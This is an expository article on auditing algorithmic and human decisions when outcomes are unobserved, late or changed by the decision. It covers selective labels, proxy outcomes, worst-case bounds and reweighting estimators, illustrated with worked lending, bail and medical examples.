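# Auditing algorithmic decisions by their outcomes when outcomes are missing, late or changed by the decision

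## What an outcome-based audit measures and which outcomes it cannot see

An outcome-based audit evaluates a decision system by what later happened to the cases it decided. The system may be a loan officer, a computer program, or a judge who sees a program's risk score. The auditor collects the results (which borrowers repaid, which defendants came back to court, which patients recovered) and works out how many of the decisions were right. Doing this continuously while the system is in use is called outcome monitoring. The main alternative is individual review, in which a person checks each decision, usually before it takes effect.

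Individual review is expensive, since somebody must read every case, and it is only as good as the reviewer. If an organisation's software decides better than its staff, review may also make the decisions worse, because staff may wrongly overrule the software more often than they correct it. Outcome monitoring seems to avoid these problems by letting the system decide, watching the results, and stepping in when they deteriorate. Guidance from US bank supervisors already gives results a similar role. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies and aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, replaced guidance from 2011. According to a summary by the consultancy Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance's advice on validating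 models concentrates on sound design and on "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's output with what happened.

Whether a system decides better than people has to be tested case by case, and the record is mixed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of success and failure. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. A widely used hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening condition, missed 67% of the patients who had it, although it went off for 18% of all patients. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) directly compares a risk score with human judgement, using a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score recommends for or against demanding cash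 bail. Decisions a judge made without the score differed from its recommendation in about 30% of cases. On two of the three kinds of misconduct tracked in the trial, following the score alone would have produced more mistakes than the judge made.

That last comparison needs a definition of a mistake, and the definition turns out to involve events that never took place.

### Decisions, outcomes and two kinds of mistake

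We call a decision an approval (D = 1) if it lets an auditor see how the case turns out, as when a lender grants a loan, a judge releases a defendant or a doctor orders a diagnostic test. We call it a denial (D = 0) if it keeps the outcome hidden.

A potential outcome is what would happen to a case under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. Each loan applicant has two, one under approval, written Y(1), and one under denial, written Y(0). Only one of them happens, so even complete records cannot include the other. Statisticians, and Liu and colleagues, call this the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

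Most audits of approvals and denials turn on the outcome under approval, so the plain letter Y stands for that one. Y = 1 means that the case would go badly if approved, and Y = 0 that it would go well. A denied applicant has a value of Y just as an approved one does, but the auditor's file contains it only where D = 1. (Anyone who goes on to the bail trial should know that Ben-Michael and colleagues code decisions the other way round: their D = 1 is cash bail, the restrictive choice.)

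It is correct to approve a case that goes well or to deny one that would have gone badly. The two possible errors are a false approval, where an approved case turns out badly (D = 1, Y = 1), and a false denial, where a denied case would have turned out well (D = 0, Y = 0). In the literature on risk prediction, a false approval is often called a false negative and a false denial a false positive, because "positive" there means a predicted bad outcome.

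The two mistakes seldom do equal harm. The cost ratio, written ℓ, is the harm of one false denial divided by the harm of one false approval. With it the auditor can put a single figure on a decision system, its average loss per case:

loss = P(D = 1, Y = 1) + ℓ × P(D = 0, Y = 0)

Here P(D = 1, Y = 1) is the share of all cases that are false approvals, and P(D = 0, Y = 0) is the share that are false denials. If ℓ = 1, the loss is the share of decisions that are wrong. If ℓ = 0.1, ten false denials weigh as much as one false approval.

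Someone has to choose ℓ, because no data set contains its right value, and the choice depends on whose harm counts. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that in lending, a default mainly harms the lender, while a false denial mainly harms the applicant. The lender also sees every default but no false denials. A lender that relies only on its own records therefore has two reasons to set ℓ low, and the second, that it cannot see false denials, is unrelated to how much harm they do.

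Judging decisions by Y alone is a simplification, as bail cases show. Drawing on earlier work, Ben-Michael and colleagues call a case preventable if the defendant would offend only if released, risky if the defendant would offend under either decision, and safe if the defendant would offend under neither. Risky cases are possible because a defendant who must post cash bail may pay it and go free. The definition above counts denial as correct for both preventable and risky defendants, although it prevents nothing in a risky case. Telling the two apart requires knowing both potential outcomes for the same person, which takes stronger assumptions. This difficulty mostly disappears for loans, because an applicant who is refused a loan cannot default on it.

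### A loan book with two possible histories

Suppose loan officers approve 6,000 of 10,000 applications and deny the other 4,000. Of the approved loans, 300 default. That is a default rate of 5%, which a manager might well take as a sign of careful lending.

How good the decisions were depends on how many of the 4,000 people who got no loan would have defaulted. The table shows the results for two assumed default rates among them, 8% and 40%.

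| | If 8% of denied applicants would have defaulted | If 40% would have |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 5,700 | 5,700 |
| Approved and defaulted (false approvals) | 300 | 300 |
| Denied, would have repaid (false denials) | 3,680 | 2,400 |
| Denied, would have defaulted | 320 | 1,600 |
| Default rate among approved loans | 5% | 5% |
| Share of correct decisions | 60.2% | 73% |

The lender can see only the top two rows, which are identical in each case. Yet if 8% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the officers could barely tell bad risks from good, and they turned away 3,680 sound borrowers to avoid 320 defaults. If 40% would have defaulted, the refused group was eight times as risky as the approved one. Officers can also usually lower the default rate by refusing every applicant they have the slightest doubt about, but the lender's accounts won't show how many sound borrowers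 they turned away.

The gap affects what the lender should do next. Suppose the lender is considering approving all 10,000 applications, and ℓ is 0.1, so that a false denial counts one-tenth as much as a false approval. If the denied applicants would default at 8%, the change adds 320 false approvals and removes 3,680 false denials, which are equivalent to 368 false approvals, so it is slightly better than the current policy. If they would default at 40%, it adds 1,600 false approvals and removes 2,400 false denials, equivalent to only 240 false approvals, so it is much worse. The lender cannot tell from the repayment records which of these conclusions is right.

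The same gap makes it hard to compare the officers fairly with any software that might replace them. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student advising a microlending company. If an officer had made a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed which was right, but if the officer had refused a loan that the software would have made, there was no record to check. The company could therefore easily test whether the software would save money by refusing more people, but could hardly test whether it would let the company lend safely to more of them, which is often the main attraction of a better predictor.

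### Selection, delay and the influence of the decision

The 4,000 outcomes are missing because of selection, which is one of three separate faults in the evidence. Selection means that earlier decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. If a judge detains a defendant, for example, the court never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. Outcomes recorded only for approved cases are called selective labels ("label" is the machine-learning word for a recorded outcome). The recorded cases are not a random sample of all cases, because judges try to release the people they trust. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. If the loan officers decided a million applications in the same way, 400,000 outcomes would be missing instead of 4,000, and the auditor would be just as uncertain about the share of correct decisions.

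Outcomes can arrive years after the decision, for approved cases as much as for denied ones. A mortgage that a bank approves this year may fail in eight years, and until then the bank's records count it among the good loans. Auditors never learn some outcomes, because people move away or stop answering letters. Waiting longer captures more of the late outcomes, but by then the organisation may have replaced the system being audited.

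A subtler problem arises when the decision changes the outcome, because the recorded outcome can then mislead. Suppose that an alarm warns of sepsis, the doctors start treatment at once, and the patient recovers. The record would look the same if the alarm had been false, so the better the doctors respond, the less accurate the alarm appears. The auditor needs the outcome without treatment, but the hospital recorded the outcome with it. Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem in criminal justice, where predictions based on records from before a reform can overstate the risk that people pose after it, because services introduced in the meantime have changed how they behave.

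Outcomes in a single loan portfolio can be missing, late and changed by the decision. Denied applicants have no repayment record, the newest loans have not had time to default, and some borrowers default partly because the lender judged them risky and charged them a higher interest rate. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. For example, an auditor who waits ten years until every loan has been repaid or has defaulted will still not know whether the denied applicants would have repaid.

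### Where the idea came from

Medicine had a name for the selection problem, verification bias, long before machine learning did. To learn how accurate a diagnostic test is, researchers compare its results with a definitive examination, but doctors usually order that examination because of the test result. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the blood test for prostate cancer as a typical case. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose reading is above some threshold, so little is known about cancer in the men below it. If no man below the threshold had a biopsy, every confirmed cancer would belong to a man with a high reading, and a careless researcher would conclude that the test detects all cancers. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983 that takes only simple arithmetic. Their review of 145 studies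 from 1976 to 1980, which *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* recounts, found unrecognized verification bias in 26%. A later review of 112 studies in major medical journals found the bias in 54%.

Economists encountered this problem when studying wages, which a survey can record only for people who have jobs. According to Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, almost all researchers until the early 1970s assumed that people with and without a recorded outcome were alike on average if their recorded characteristics matched. That assumption then came under sharp criticism. In a 1979 paper, James Heckman modelled the process that determines whose wage is recorded and used the model to correct the estimate. Manski, whose paper appeared in a journal in 1989, asked what could be learned from the data without any assumptions about that process.

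His example was a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985 and tried to find them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21, about a third, now had a home. The 42 men they did not find might all have been housed or all still homeless, so the share of all 106 who had a home could lie anywhere between 20% and 59%. The arithmetic is the same for refused borrowers, although these men's outcomes were missing because interviewers could not find them rather than because of a lending decision.

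Lenders eventually learn whether accepted applicants repay, but they never learn whether rejected applicants would have, as *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) points out. They call attempts to fill this gap "reject inference". Evaluations of credit scores often use only accepted applicants. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) instead looked at how rejected applicants had fared with other kinds of credit. This was possible because more than 90% of the applicants in its sample had at least one loan product on their credit report. The rejected applicants defaulted more often on every product. This is good evidence that they were riskier than accepted applicants, but weaker evidence of how much riskier they would have been on the loan they were refused. In the invented loan book, for example, a default rate above 5% could be 8% or 40%.

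The problem's current name, selective labels, dates from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and four colleagues. The paper compares human decisions with an algorithm's predictions, using bail as its main case. It proposes a method called contraction, which makes this comparison by using the differences between lenient and strict decision-makers. It also deals with information that judges see in the courtroom but that no database contains. This information may bear on both the decision to release a defendant and what the defendant does afterwards, so two defendants with identical files, one released and one held, may differ in risk.

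The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate" accuracy throughout their working life. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy computed only from observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most, for instance if the people who were refused bail would not have offended again.

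A model's accuracy among patients who were examined can be a poor guide to its accuracy among those who were not. Suppose that among patients with a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), one in ten has a heart condition that the ECG does not show. Doctors, going by chest pain and blood tests, order an invasive examination for 80% of the patients who have the condition and 10% of those who do not. Among patients with a normal ECG, 47% of those examined are then ill, compared with about 2% of those not examined. Software trained on the examined patients will learn to treat a normal ECG as a bad sign. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes this mechanism and tests three ECG models on hospital records. It scores each model by the chance that a patient who had the outcome received a higher risk score than one who did not, so 0.5 is no better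 than guessing. The models scored between 0.74 and 0.77 among examined patients, but between 0.38 and 0.48 among unexamined patients. The outcome for examined patients was an operation to restore blood flow. Unexamined patients had no examination results to use, so their outcome was death or another serious cardiac event within 30 days. Some of the drop may come from this difference in outcomes, though the difference alone would not be expected to reverse a ranking.

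## Choosing the outcome and calculating how far the missing cases could change the verdict

Before doing any arithmetic, an auditor has to choose the outcome by which to judge the decisions and the alternative to compare them with. The alternative matters because a lender that learns its officers are wrong in 30% of cases still does not know whether anything else would do better. The auditor should also fix the cost ratio ℓ, preferably before anyone knows which value favours which system.

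The choice of alternative determines what old records can show. An auditor can run software over last year's applications to see what it would have decided on each. But as D'Amour notes, if an officer decided a case with the software's advice, nobody can also observe how that officer would have decided it without the advice. Old records can therefore help to compare the officers' actual decisions with those the software would have made alone, but measuring how the advice affects the officers requires a trial.

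### When the recorded outcome stands in for another

Courts want to know whether a released defendant commits another crime, but their files record re-arrests. Re-arrest is a proxy outcome, a recorded measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) analyses proxies with a causal diagram, in which Y\* is the outcome that decision-makers care about and Y is the proxy. In the diagram, the decision depends on recorded facts about the case and on facts known only to the person deciding it, and it may influence both Y\* and Y.

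The diagram shows five ways recorded outcomes can mislead. Four arise only when the decision affects the outcome, including selective labels and decisions that change what happens. The fifth, outcome measurement error, is a systematic difference between Y and Y\* that can occur without such an effect. It would remain even if the auditor recovered the outcome of every denied case.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, documents such an error in software that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs as a proxy for how ill they would be. The study covered about 50,000 insured patients at one hospital, and insurance claims supplied everyone's costs, so no outcomes were missing. The software treated Black and White patients alike when judged by cost. In the top 5% of risk scores,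 later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The discrepancy arose because the health system spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate prediction of cost was therefore a biased prediction of illness, and an audit that used cost as its outcome would have passed this software. The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors made most of the final enrolment decisions but did little to correct the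 problem. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the programme had drawn patients at random within each band of scores.

A proxy can also reverse the ranking of two systems. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of two people with the same arrest record, the second of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has little effect on whether they commit crimes, the second person has probably committed fewer, because fewer offences there lead to the same record. But the second person is also more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better and crimes worse than a model that does not, and an auditor with only arrest data will prefer the model that is worse at predicting crime.

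Nobody can observe all crimes, so the paper had to simulate offending when it tested this argument on 25,918 felony arrests. Its medical test provides firmer evidence. Using a synthetic version of the hospital data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 facts about each patient and the other with 128, omitting past spending and demographic details. The smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the programme had. Adding information is generally safe if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, but an auditor needs some reason to believe that it does.

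That belief is hard to defend for arrests. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite earlier research that found speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for driving speed, which was estimated from mobile phone movement. Some criminologists have regarded arrests for violent crime as an exception, partly because police have less discretion over whether to make them. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime also varies with the characteristics of the offence, including the offender's race.

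Since Y\* is not in the file, an auditor cannot measure a proxy's error directly. Guerdan and colleagues recommend several indirect checks. In the "Oracle Test", which they credit to earlier work on child welfare, the auditor supposes that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what would still be worrying about it. A perfect predictor of default, for instance, might still treat a borrower who misses the last payment like one who never pays at all. Another check is to test how well a model that predicts one proxy predicts others, such as foster placements and hospital visits in child welfare. The hospital study similarly compared predicted costs with chronic conditions. Agreement between proxies is weaker evidence if they share a source of error, as arrests and convictions do because both begin with the police.

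The calculations that follow assume that the recorded outcome is the one the audit is meant to measure. This is often reasonable for a loan, because default is close to what the lender cares about. In a bail audit, however, the calculations put limits on the rate of re-arrest, not on the rate of crime.

### The widest range that the records allow

Manski's method of trying both extremes, which gave a range for the homeless men in Minneapolis, works for the loan book too. If none of the 4,000 denied applicants would have defaulted, the default rate over all 10,000 is 300/10,000, or 3%. If all of them would have, it is 4,300/10,000, or 43%. These two figures are worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the records when the auditor assumes nothing about the missing cases. In symbols:

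P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1) × P(D = 1) + P(Y = 1 | D = 0) × P(D = 0)

The records supply every term except P(Y = 1 | D = 0), the default rate among denied applicants, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The distance between the bounds is therefore P(D = 0), the share of cases without an outcome, which is 40 percentage points here. That share may be larger than the share of denials because, as Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) point out in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, a lender also sees no outcome for people who turn down its loan offer. If 500 of the 10,000 applicants had turned down an offer, the range would be 5 points wider.

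The share of wrong decisions also lies between 3% and 43%, but under the opposite assumptions. It is 3% if everyone the officers denied would have defaulted, and 43% if they all would have repaid. Every value in this range is consistent with the same loan book, so no statistical technique can narrow it without an added assumption or new data. The range is nearly useless for judging the officers. It is easier to tell whether something else would do better than they did, because most of the missing outcomes don't affect that comparison.

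### The officers and an algorithm

Suppose the lender runs a new algorithm on the same 10,000 applications. The algorithm would approve 6,000, as the officers did, but it would deny 1,000 of the loans they approved, 150 of which defaulted, and approve 1,000 of the applications they denied. The table sorts the applications by the officers' decision and the algorithm's, with r as the unknown default rate among the 1,000 that only the algorithm would approve.

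| Officers | Algorithm | Applications | Would default | Officers' mistakes | Algorithm's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 5,000 | 150 | 150 false approvals | 150 false approvals |
| Approve | Deny | 1,000 | 150 | 150 false approvals | 850 false denials |
| Deny | Approve | 1,000 | 1,000r | 1,000(1 − r) false denials | 1,000r false approvals |
| Deny | Deny | 3,000 | unknown | unknown | the same as the officers' |

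Where the officers and the algorithm agree, they make the same mistakes, which cancel when the auditor subtracts one loss from the other. The auditor therefore doesn't need 3,000 of the 4,000 missing outcomes to compare them. This assumes that borrowers behave the same way whether a person or a program approved them, and that lending to one applicant does not affect whether another repays.

Where the algorithm is stricter than the officers, the lender can tell from repayment records exactly what would have changed. Denying those 1,000 loans would have avoided 150 false approvals and caused 850 false denials. A lender considering only this change could therefore calculate its value at any cost ratio. The change is an improvement if 850ℓ is less than 150, so when ℓ is below about 0.18. Where the algorithm is more lenient, the lender has no such records, so the change could add 1,000 false approvals,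 remove 1,000 false denials, or produce any mix of the two that totals 1,000.

Putting the two parts together gives the algorithm's loss minus the officers' loss:

difference = [850ℓ − 150 + 1,000r − 1,000(1 − r)ℓ] / 10,000 = (1 + ℓ) × (1,000r − 150) / 10,000

Only r is unknown. Each of the 1,000 applicants who would default rather than repay adds one false approval to the algorithm's mistakes and takes one false denial, which counts as ℓ, off the officers'. The difference therefore shifts by 1 + ℓ for each such applicant. Between the extremes of r = 0 and r = 1 it shifts by (1 + ℓ) × 1,000/10,000. The general rule, which D'Amour derives from the work of Ben-Michael and colleagues, is:

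width of the bounds = (1 + ℓ) × share of cases that the officers deny and the algorithm approves

If ℓ = 1, the width is 20 percentage points, and the algorithm's share of wrong decisions could be anything from 3 points lower than the officers' to 17 points higher. The bounds don't indicate which values inside them are likely, so this range is not evidence against the algorithm, even though most of it is unfavourable.

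The algorithm does better than the officers if r is below 15% and worse if r is above 15%. It would replace 1,000 borrowers the officers approved, 150 of whom defaulted, with 1,000 others, so it does better only if the new group defaults less often. The break-even point does not depend on ℓ because the number of approvals stays the same, so each extra false approval comes with exactly one extra false denial.

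This property holds only when the algorithm and the officers approve the same number of people. Suppose the algorithm approved all the officers' loans and the extra 1,000 applicants as well. It would do better than the officers if r were below ℓ/(1 + ℓ), which is 50% when ℓ = 1 but only about 9% when ℓ = 0.1. People who disagree about the harm of refusing a sound borrower could therefore disagree about whether the algorithm did better, even if they knew r exactly.

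An auditor who bounds each system's share of wrong decisions separately and then subtracts gets too wide a range for the difference. The officers' share is between 3% and 43% and the algorithm's is between 10% and 50%, so subtracting puts the algorithm's share anywhere from 33 points lower to 47 points higher. Those extremes are impossible, because they require the 3,000 applicants whom both would deny to default when one share is calculated and repay when the other is. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, show how to avoid this by bounding the difference directly, and prove that doing so helps most when there is great uncertainty about the cases that both systems deny.

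### Algorithms that are better whatever the missing outcomes are

An auditor can sometimes prove that one algorithm is better than another without learning any of the missing outcomes. This matters in US employment law, for example, where a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. Somebody has to establish whether such an alternative exists, often from incomplete records.

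Liu, Molinari and Velez compare an existing algorithm with every other algorithm that could use the same recorded facts. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each of two groups of people, and unfairness by the gap between the shares of the two groups that receive a given decision, such as approval. An alternative is better if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. The gap depends only on decisions, which are all known, so missing outcomes affect only the two measures of accuracy.

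An auditor can fill in the missing outcomes in many ways, and an alternative could make fewer mistakes than the existing algorithm under some of them and more under others. The paper proves that the auditor needs to check only the assumption that the existing algorithm was right about every missing case, because no other assumption makes that algorithm harder to improve on. If an alternative makes fewer mistakes under this assumption, it makes fewer under all the others too.

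Suppose, for example, that there is a single group, both kinds of mistake count equally, and a lender's software recommends denying a certain type of application. Officers make the final decision and have approved 900 of 1,000 such applications. Of these borrowers, 800 repaid and 100 defaulted. Even if all 100 applicants who were denied would have defaulted, as the software predicted, approving every application would produce 200 mistakes and denying every one would produce 800. Approval is therefore certain to be better, by at least 600 mistakes. If the officers had approved only 300 applications and 290 of those borrowers had repaid, the same assumption would give 710 mistakes for approval and 290 for denial, so the records would not settle which was better. Approval is certain to be better only when the software is known to have been wrong in more than half of all applications of that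 type, including those with missing outcomes.

What an auditor can learn depends on whose decisions produced the outcomes. In this example, the new rule is more lenient than the software, but the auditor can still check that added leniency because the records come from the officers' decisions.

With two groups, the calculation must also require that neither group loses accuracy and that the gap between them does not grow. When the existing algorithm fails the check, Liu, Molinari and Velez construct a single replacement that, whatever the missing outcomes are, lowers the share of wrong decisions in both groups by at least a stated amount without widening the gap. No algorithm that is at least as fair as the existing one can guarantee both groups a larger gain. If the existing algorithm passes, there is at least one way to fill in the missing outcomes so that no alternative is better. A better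 algorithm may still exist, but these records and measures cannot establish that one does.

So far, the result covers only the case where both kinds of mistake count as equally harmful, and it needs every kind of case to include some recorded good outcomes and some recorded bad ones. A fairness measure based on false denials would again depend on the missing outcomes, because nobody knows which denials were false. The proof also concerns the whole population rather than a sample, and the authors are still developing the statistical test an auditor with a limited number of files would need.

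### When the bounds are enough

Bounds give a verdict if the whole range lies on one side of zero. When the alternative is purely stricter than the officers, the range is a single number, so there is always a verdict unless that number is zero. There can also be a verdict when the alternative is more lenient in places. Suppose ℓ = 1 and an algorithm would deny 1,000 of the loans the officers approved, 700 of which defaulted, and approve 300 applicants the officers denied. Its denials remove 700 mistakes and add 300. Even if all 300 new borrowers default, the algorithm makes 100 fewer mistakes than the officers.

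Bounds can also show that an algorithm is worse than the officers it would replace. If only 50 of the 1,000 loans had defaulted, the algorithm's denials would prevent 50 mistakes and add 950, a net increase of 900. If it also approved 500 new applicants, those approvals could remove at most 500 mistakes, so it would make at least 400 more than the officers. Competent officers seldom approve a recognisable group in which most loans default, so at ℓ = 1 an auditor will probably find it easier to rule out a replacement than to endorse one. A lower ℓ favours stricter replacements because fewer defaults are enough to justify a denial.

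Guerdan and colleagues reached an unfavourable verdict of this kind on a health programme, but they needed an extra assumption. They took about 48,000 records from the synthetic hospital data and compared enrolment by doctors who saw a risk score with enrolment by the score alone. They report that assumption-free bounds tend to be uninformative, so they also assumed a limit on how strongly unrecorded information could have influenced the doctors. They then calculated the range for many cost ratios instead of choosing one. When turning away a sick patient did ten times as much harm as enrolling a healthy one (ℓ = 10), the whole range lay above zero, so the score alone did worse. They do not offer this as a conclusive assessment of the real programme, because the data are synthetic and their analysis is narrow. Still, calculating the verdict across cost ratios is a good habit for any audit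 because it shows which disagreements about ℓ would change the result.

The ends of a range are estimates. If the lender treats its 10,000 applications as a sample of future ones, the 150 defaults in 1,000 loans are consistent with a long-run rate of roughly 13% to 17%, and the break-even point is uncertain by the same amount. Sampling error is more likely to leave the true value outside a narrower range. In simulations with small samples, Guerdan and colleagues found that their narrower interval missed the true difference more often than the wide one did. An auditor should add a margin for sampling error before concluding that a range excludes zero.

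If the range still includes zero, the records are not enough to choose between the two systems, and the auditor needs an assumption or more data. A sensitivity analysis measures how different the denied cases would have to be from similar approved ones to overturn a conclusion, as Rambachan and colleagues did with loan applications to an Australian bank. Data from a trial with two sets of human decisions can also narrow the bounds. With either approach, the auditor can use the break-even point to work out what to look for. The lender in the example needs to know only whether the default rate of the 1,000 denied applicants whom the algorithm would approve is above or below about 15%, not the rate for all 4,000.

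## Correcting for selection with the recorded facts of each case

The 4,000 denied applicants have no repayment records, but their application forms are on file. If the officers approved some people with similar forms, those borrowers' repayments may indicate how the denied applicants would have done. How far an auditor can trust that comparison depends on why the officers approved one applicant and denied another with a similar form.

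Suppose the only useful fact on the form is a credit score, and the auditor sorts the 10,000 applicants into two bands by it.

| | Band one | Band two | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Approved | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Defaults among approved loans | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Default rate among approved loans | 3% | 15% | 5% |
| Weight of each approved loan | 1.2 | 4 | |
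| Defaults after weighting | 180 | 600 | 780 |

Band one accounts for 83% of the approved loans but only 60% of the applicants. The 5% default rate therefore comes from a safer mix of people than the full group of applicants.

### Reweighting, prediction and a combination of the two

Reweighting counts each approved borrower more than once, to represent denied applicants in the same band. The officers approved one in four applicants in band two, so each borrower there counts four times, once for themselves and three times for applicants the officers denied. Each borrower in band one counts 1.2 times. These weights raise the number of defaults from the 300 recorded to 780, and the estimated default rate for all 10,000 applicants from 5% to 7.8%.

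In general, let X stand for the recorded facts of a case and e(X) for the chance of approval given those facts. The weight is 1/e(X), and

reweighted default rate = (1/n) × Σ D × Y / e(X)

where n is the number of cases and Σ adds up over all of them. A denied case has D = 0 and contributes nothing, so the formula never needs a missing outcome.

The auditor can also predict the missing outcomes. Let m(X) be the default rate among approved cases with facts X. Then

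predicted default rate = (1/n) × Σ m(X)

Predicting 3% for everyone in band one and 15% for everyone in band two again gives 780 defaults. Of these, 480 are among the denied applicants, who have a predicted default rate of 12%.

The two methods agree here because the auditor can read both rates straight off the table. A real file may hold hundreds of facts, and few applicants share the same combination of them. The auditor then has to estimate e(X) and m(X) with statistical models, either of which may be wrong. The doubly robust estimator uses both:

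doubly robust default rate = (1/n) × Σ [ m(X) + D × (Y − m(X)) / e(X) ]

A doubly robust estimate starts from the predictions and corrects them by their errors on approved cases, weighted to represent all applicants. Suppose a poor model predicts 5% for every applicant, or 500 defaults in all. Among approved loans, it predicts 100 too many defaults in band one and 100 too few in band two. After weighting, the corrections are −120 and +400, which bring the total back to 780. If the predictions are right and the weights are wrong, the errors in each band add up to zero, so the wrong weights don't change the total. But if an auditor predicts 5% for everyone and also gives every loan the same weight, the errors cancel across the bands and the estimate stays at 5%. Either the predictions or the weights have to be right, or both nearly right, because the remaining bias depends on the product of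 their errors.

The same formulas work for anything an auditor can calculate case by case, including mistakes. In the earlier comparison of the officers with an algorithm, the unknown was r, the default rate of the 1,000 denied applicants whom the algorithm would approve. The counts in that example are consistent with a rule that approves everyone in band one and nobody in band two. Under that rule, the 1,000 are the band-one applicants whom the officers denied, and the estimate of r is 3%, far below the break-even rate of 15%. With ℓ = 1, the algorithm's share of wrong decisions is then an estimated 2.4 percentage points lower than the officers'. The bounds alone allowed anything from 3 points lower to 17 points higher.

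### What the correction assumes

The first assumption is selection on recorded facts: among cases with the same recorded facts, approved and denied cases carry the same risk. In symbols,

P(Y = 1 | D = 0, X) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, X)

Statisticians also call such outcomes "missing at random", a confusing name because the officers need not have decided at random. The second assumption is overlap, meaning that e(X) is above zero for every kind of case in the population. It should be well above zero to keep the weights manageable.

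An auditor can partly check overlap by counting approvals among each kind of applicant. As Ulichney and Coston (2026) note in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, the data cannot directly test selection on recorded facts. That test would require the outcomes of denied cases, which are missing.

Ulichney and Coston also consider a model that is about to be used on a new population, such as one hospital's prediction tool going to another hospital. The auditor multiplies each weight by a second one, which measures how common that kind of case is in the new population relative to the old. Suppose the lender opens a branch where 70% of applicants belong to band two instead of 40%. The weight of each approved loan in band two rises from 4 to 7, the weight in band one falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and the estimated default rate is 11.4%. This also assumes that a band-two applicant is equally risky at both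 branches, which the auditor cannot test until the new branch has outcomes. In experiments with intensive-care records, Ulichney and Coston's doubly robust version of the method estimated a model's true error more accurately than methods that corrected only for selection or only for the change in population.

Both assumptions also require the facts to mean the same thing for approved and denied cases. *Hidden Tails* (2026) describes how this fails in public files from LendingClub, a US online lender that issued 53,367 loans in 2012 and rejected 337,277 applications. The files give a rejected applicant's exact credit score, but only the midpoint of a range for a borrower. The loan amount for a rejected applicant is the sum requested, while for a borrower it may be a smaller sum the lender chose. An auditor who matched the two groups on loan amount would sometimes pair people who had asked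 for quite different loans.

### When the decision-maker knows more than the file

Suppose the officers interview everyone in band two and approve the 1,000 who give a convincing account of their finances, but nobody records the accounts. The approved borrowers default at 15%, while the 3,000 others would have defaulted at 40%. If band one is as before, the true default rate over all applicants is 15.3%, about twice the estimate of 7.8%. The doubly robust estimator has the same error, because both of its models use the same incomplete facts. The error grows as the officers get better at judging people in interviews.

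The ECG study by Schubert and colleagues includes a simulation of this failure. Simulated doctors decided whom to test based partly on the ECG and partly on a clinical sign that the prediction model never received. The sign was present in 90% of patients whose disease the ECG could not show and in 10% of the others. A model trained on tested patients ranked the untested ones worse than chance, scoring 0.378 where guessing would score 0.5. Reweighting by the chance of a test, estimated from the ECG information alone, left the score at 0.378. Weights that also used the clinical sign raised it to 0.638, even though the model still did not use the sign to make predictions.

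One inexpensive precaution is to have decision-makers record what they relied on while they still remember it. The auditor can use those notes to calculate weights even if the algorithm under audit never receives them as input.

Schubert and colleagues also tried changing the outcome that the model predicts. In the simulation, a model trained only on disease that the ECG could reveal also scored 0.638, though its probabilities were less accurate. They then trained models on patients in Chongqing, China, and applied them to untested emergency patients at another hospital. Models for forms of heart attack that tend to show on an ECG scored between 0.68 and 0.71 at predicting serious cardiac events. A model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.31. This remedy requires records that distinguish the forms of the disease, and a bank has no obvious equivalent for defaults.

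Some methods are designed to correct directly for unrecorded information. One relies on a "shadow variable", a recorded fact that predicts the outcome but is unrelated to approval among cases with the same outcome and the same other facts. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines a German bank's data that Bücker and co-authors had analysed with such a method in 2013. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of the accepted borrowers had defaulted. None of the recorded characteristics could serve as a shadow variable.

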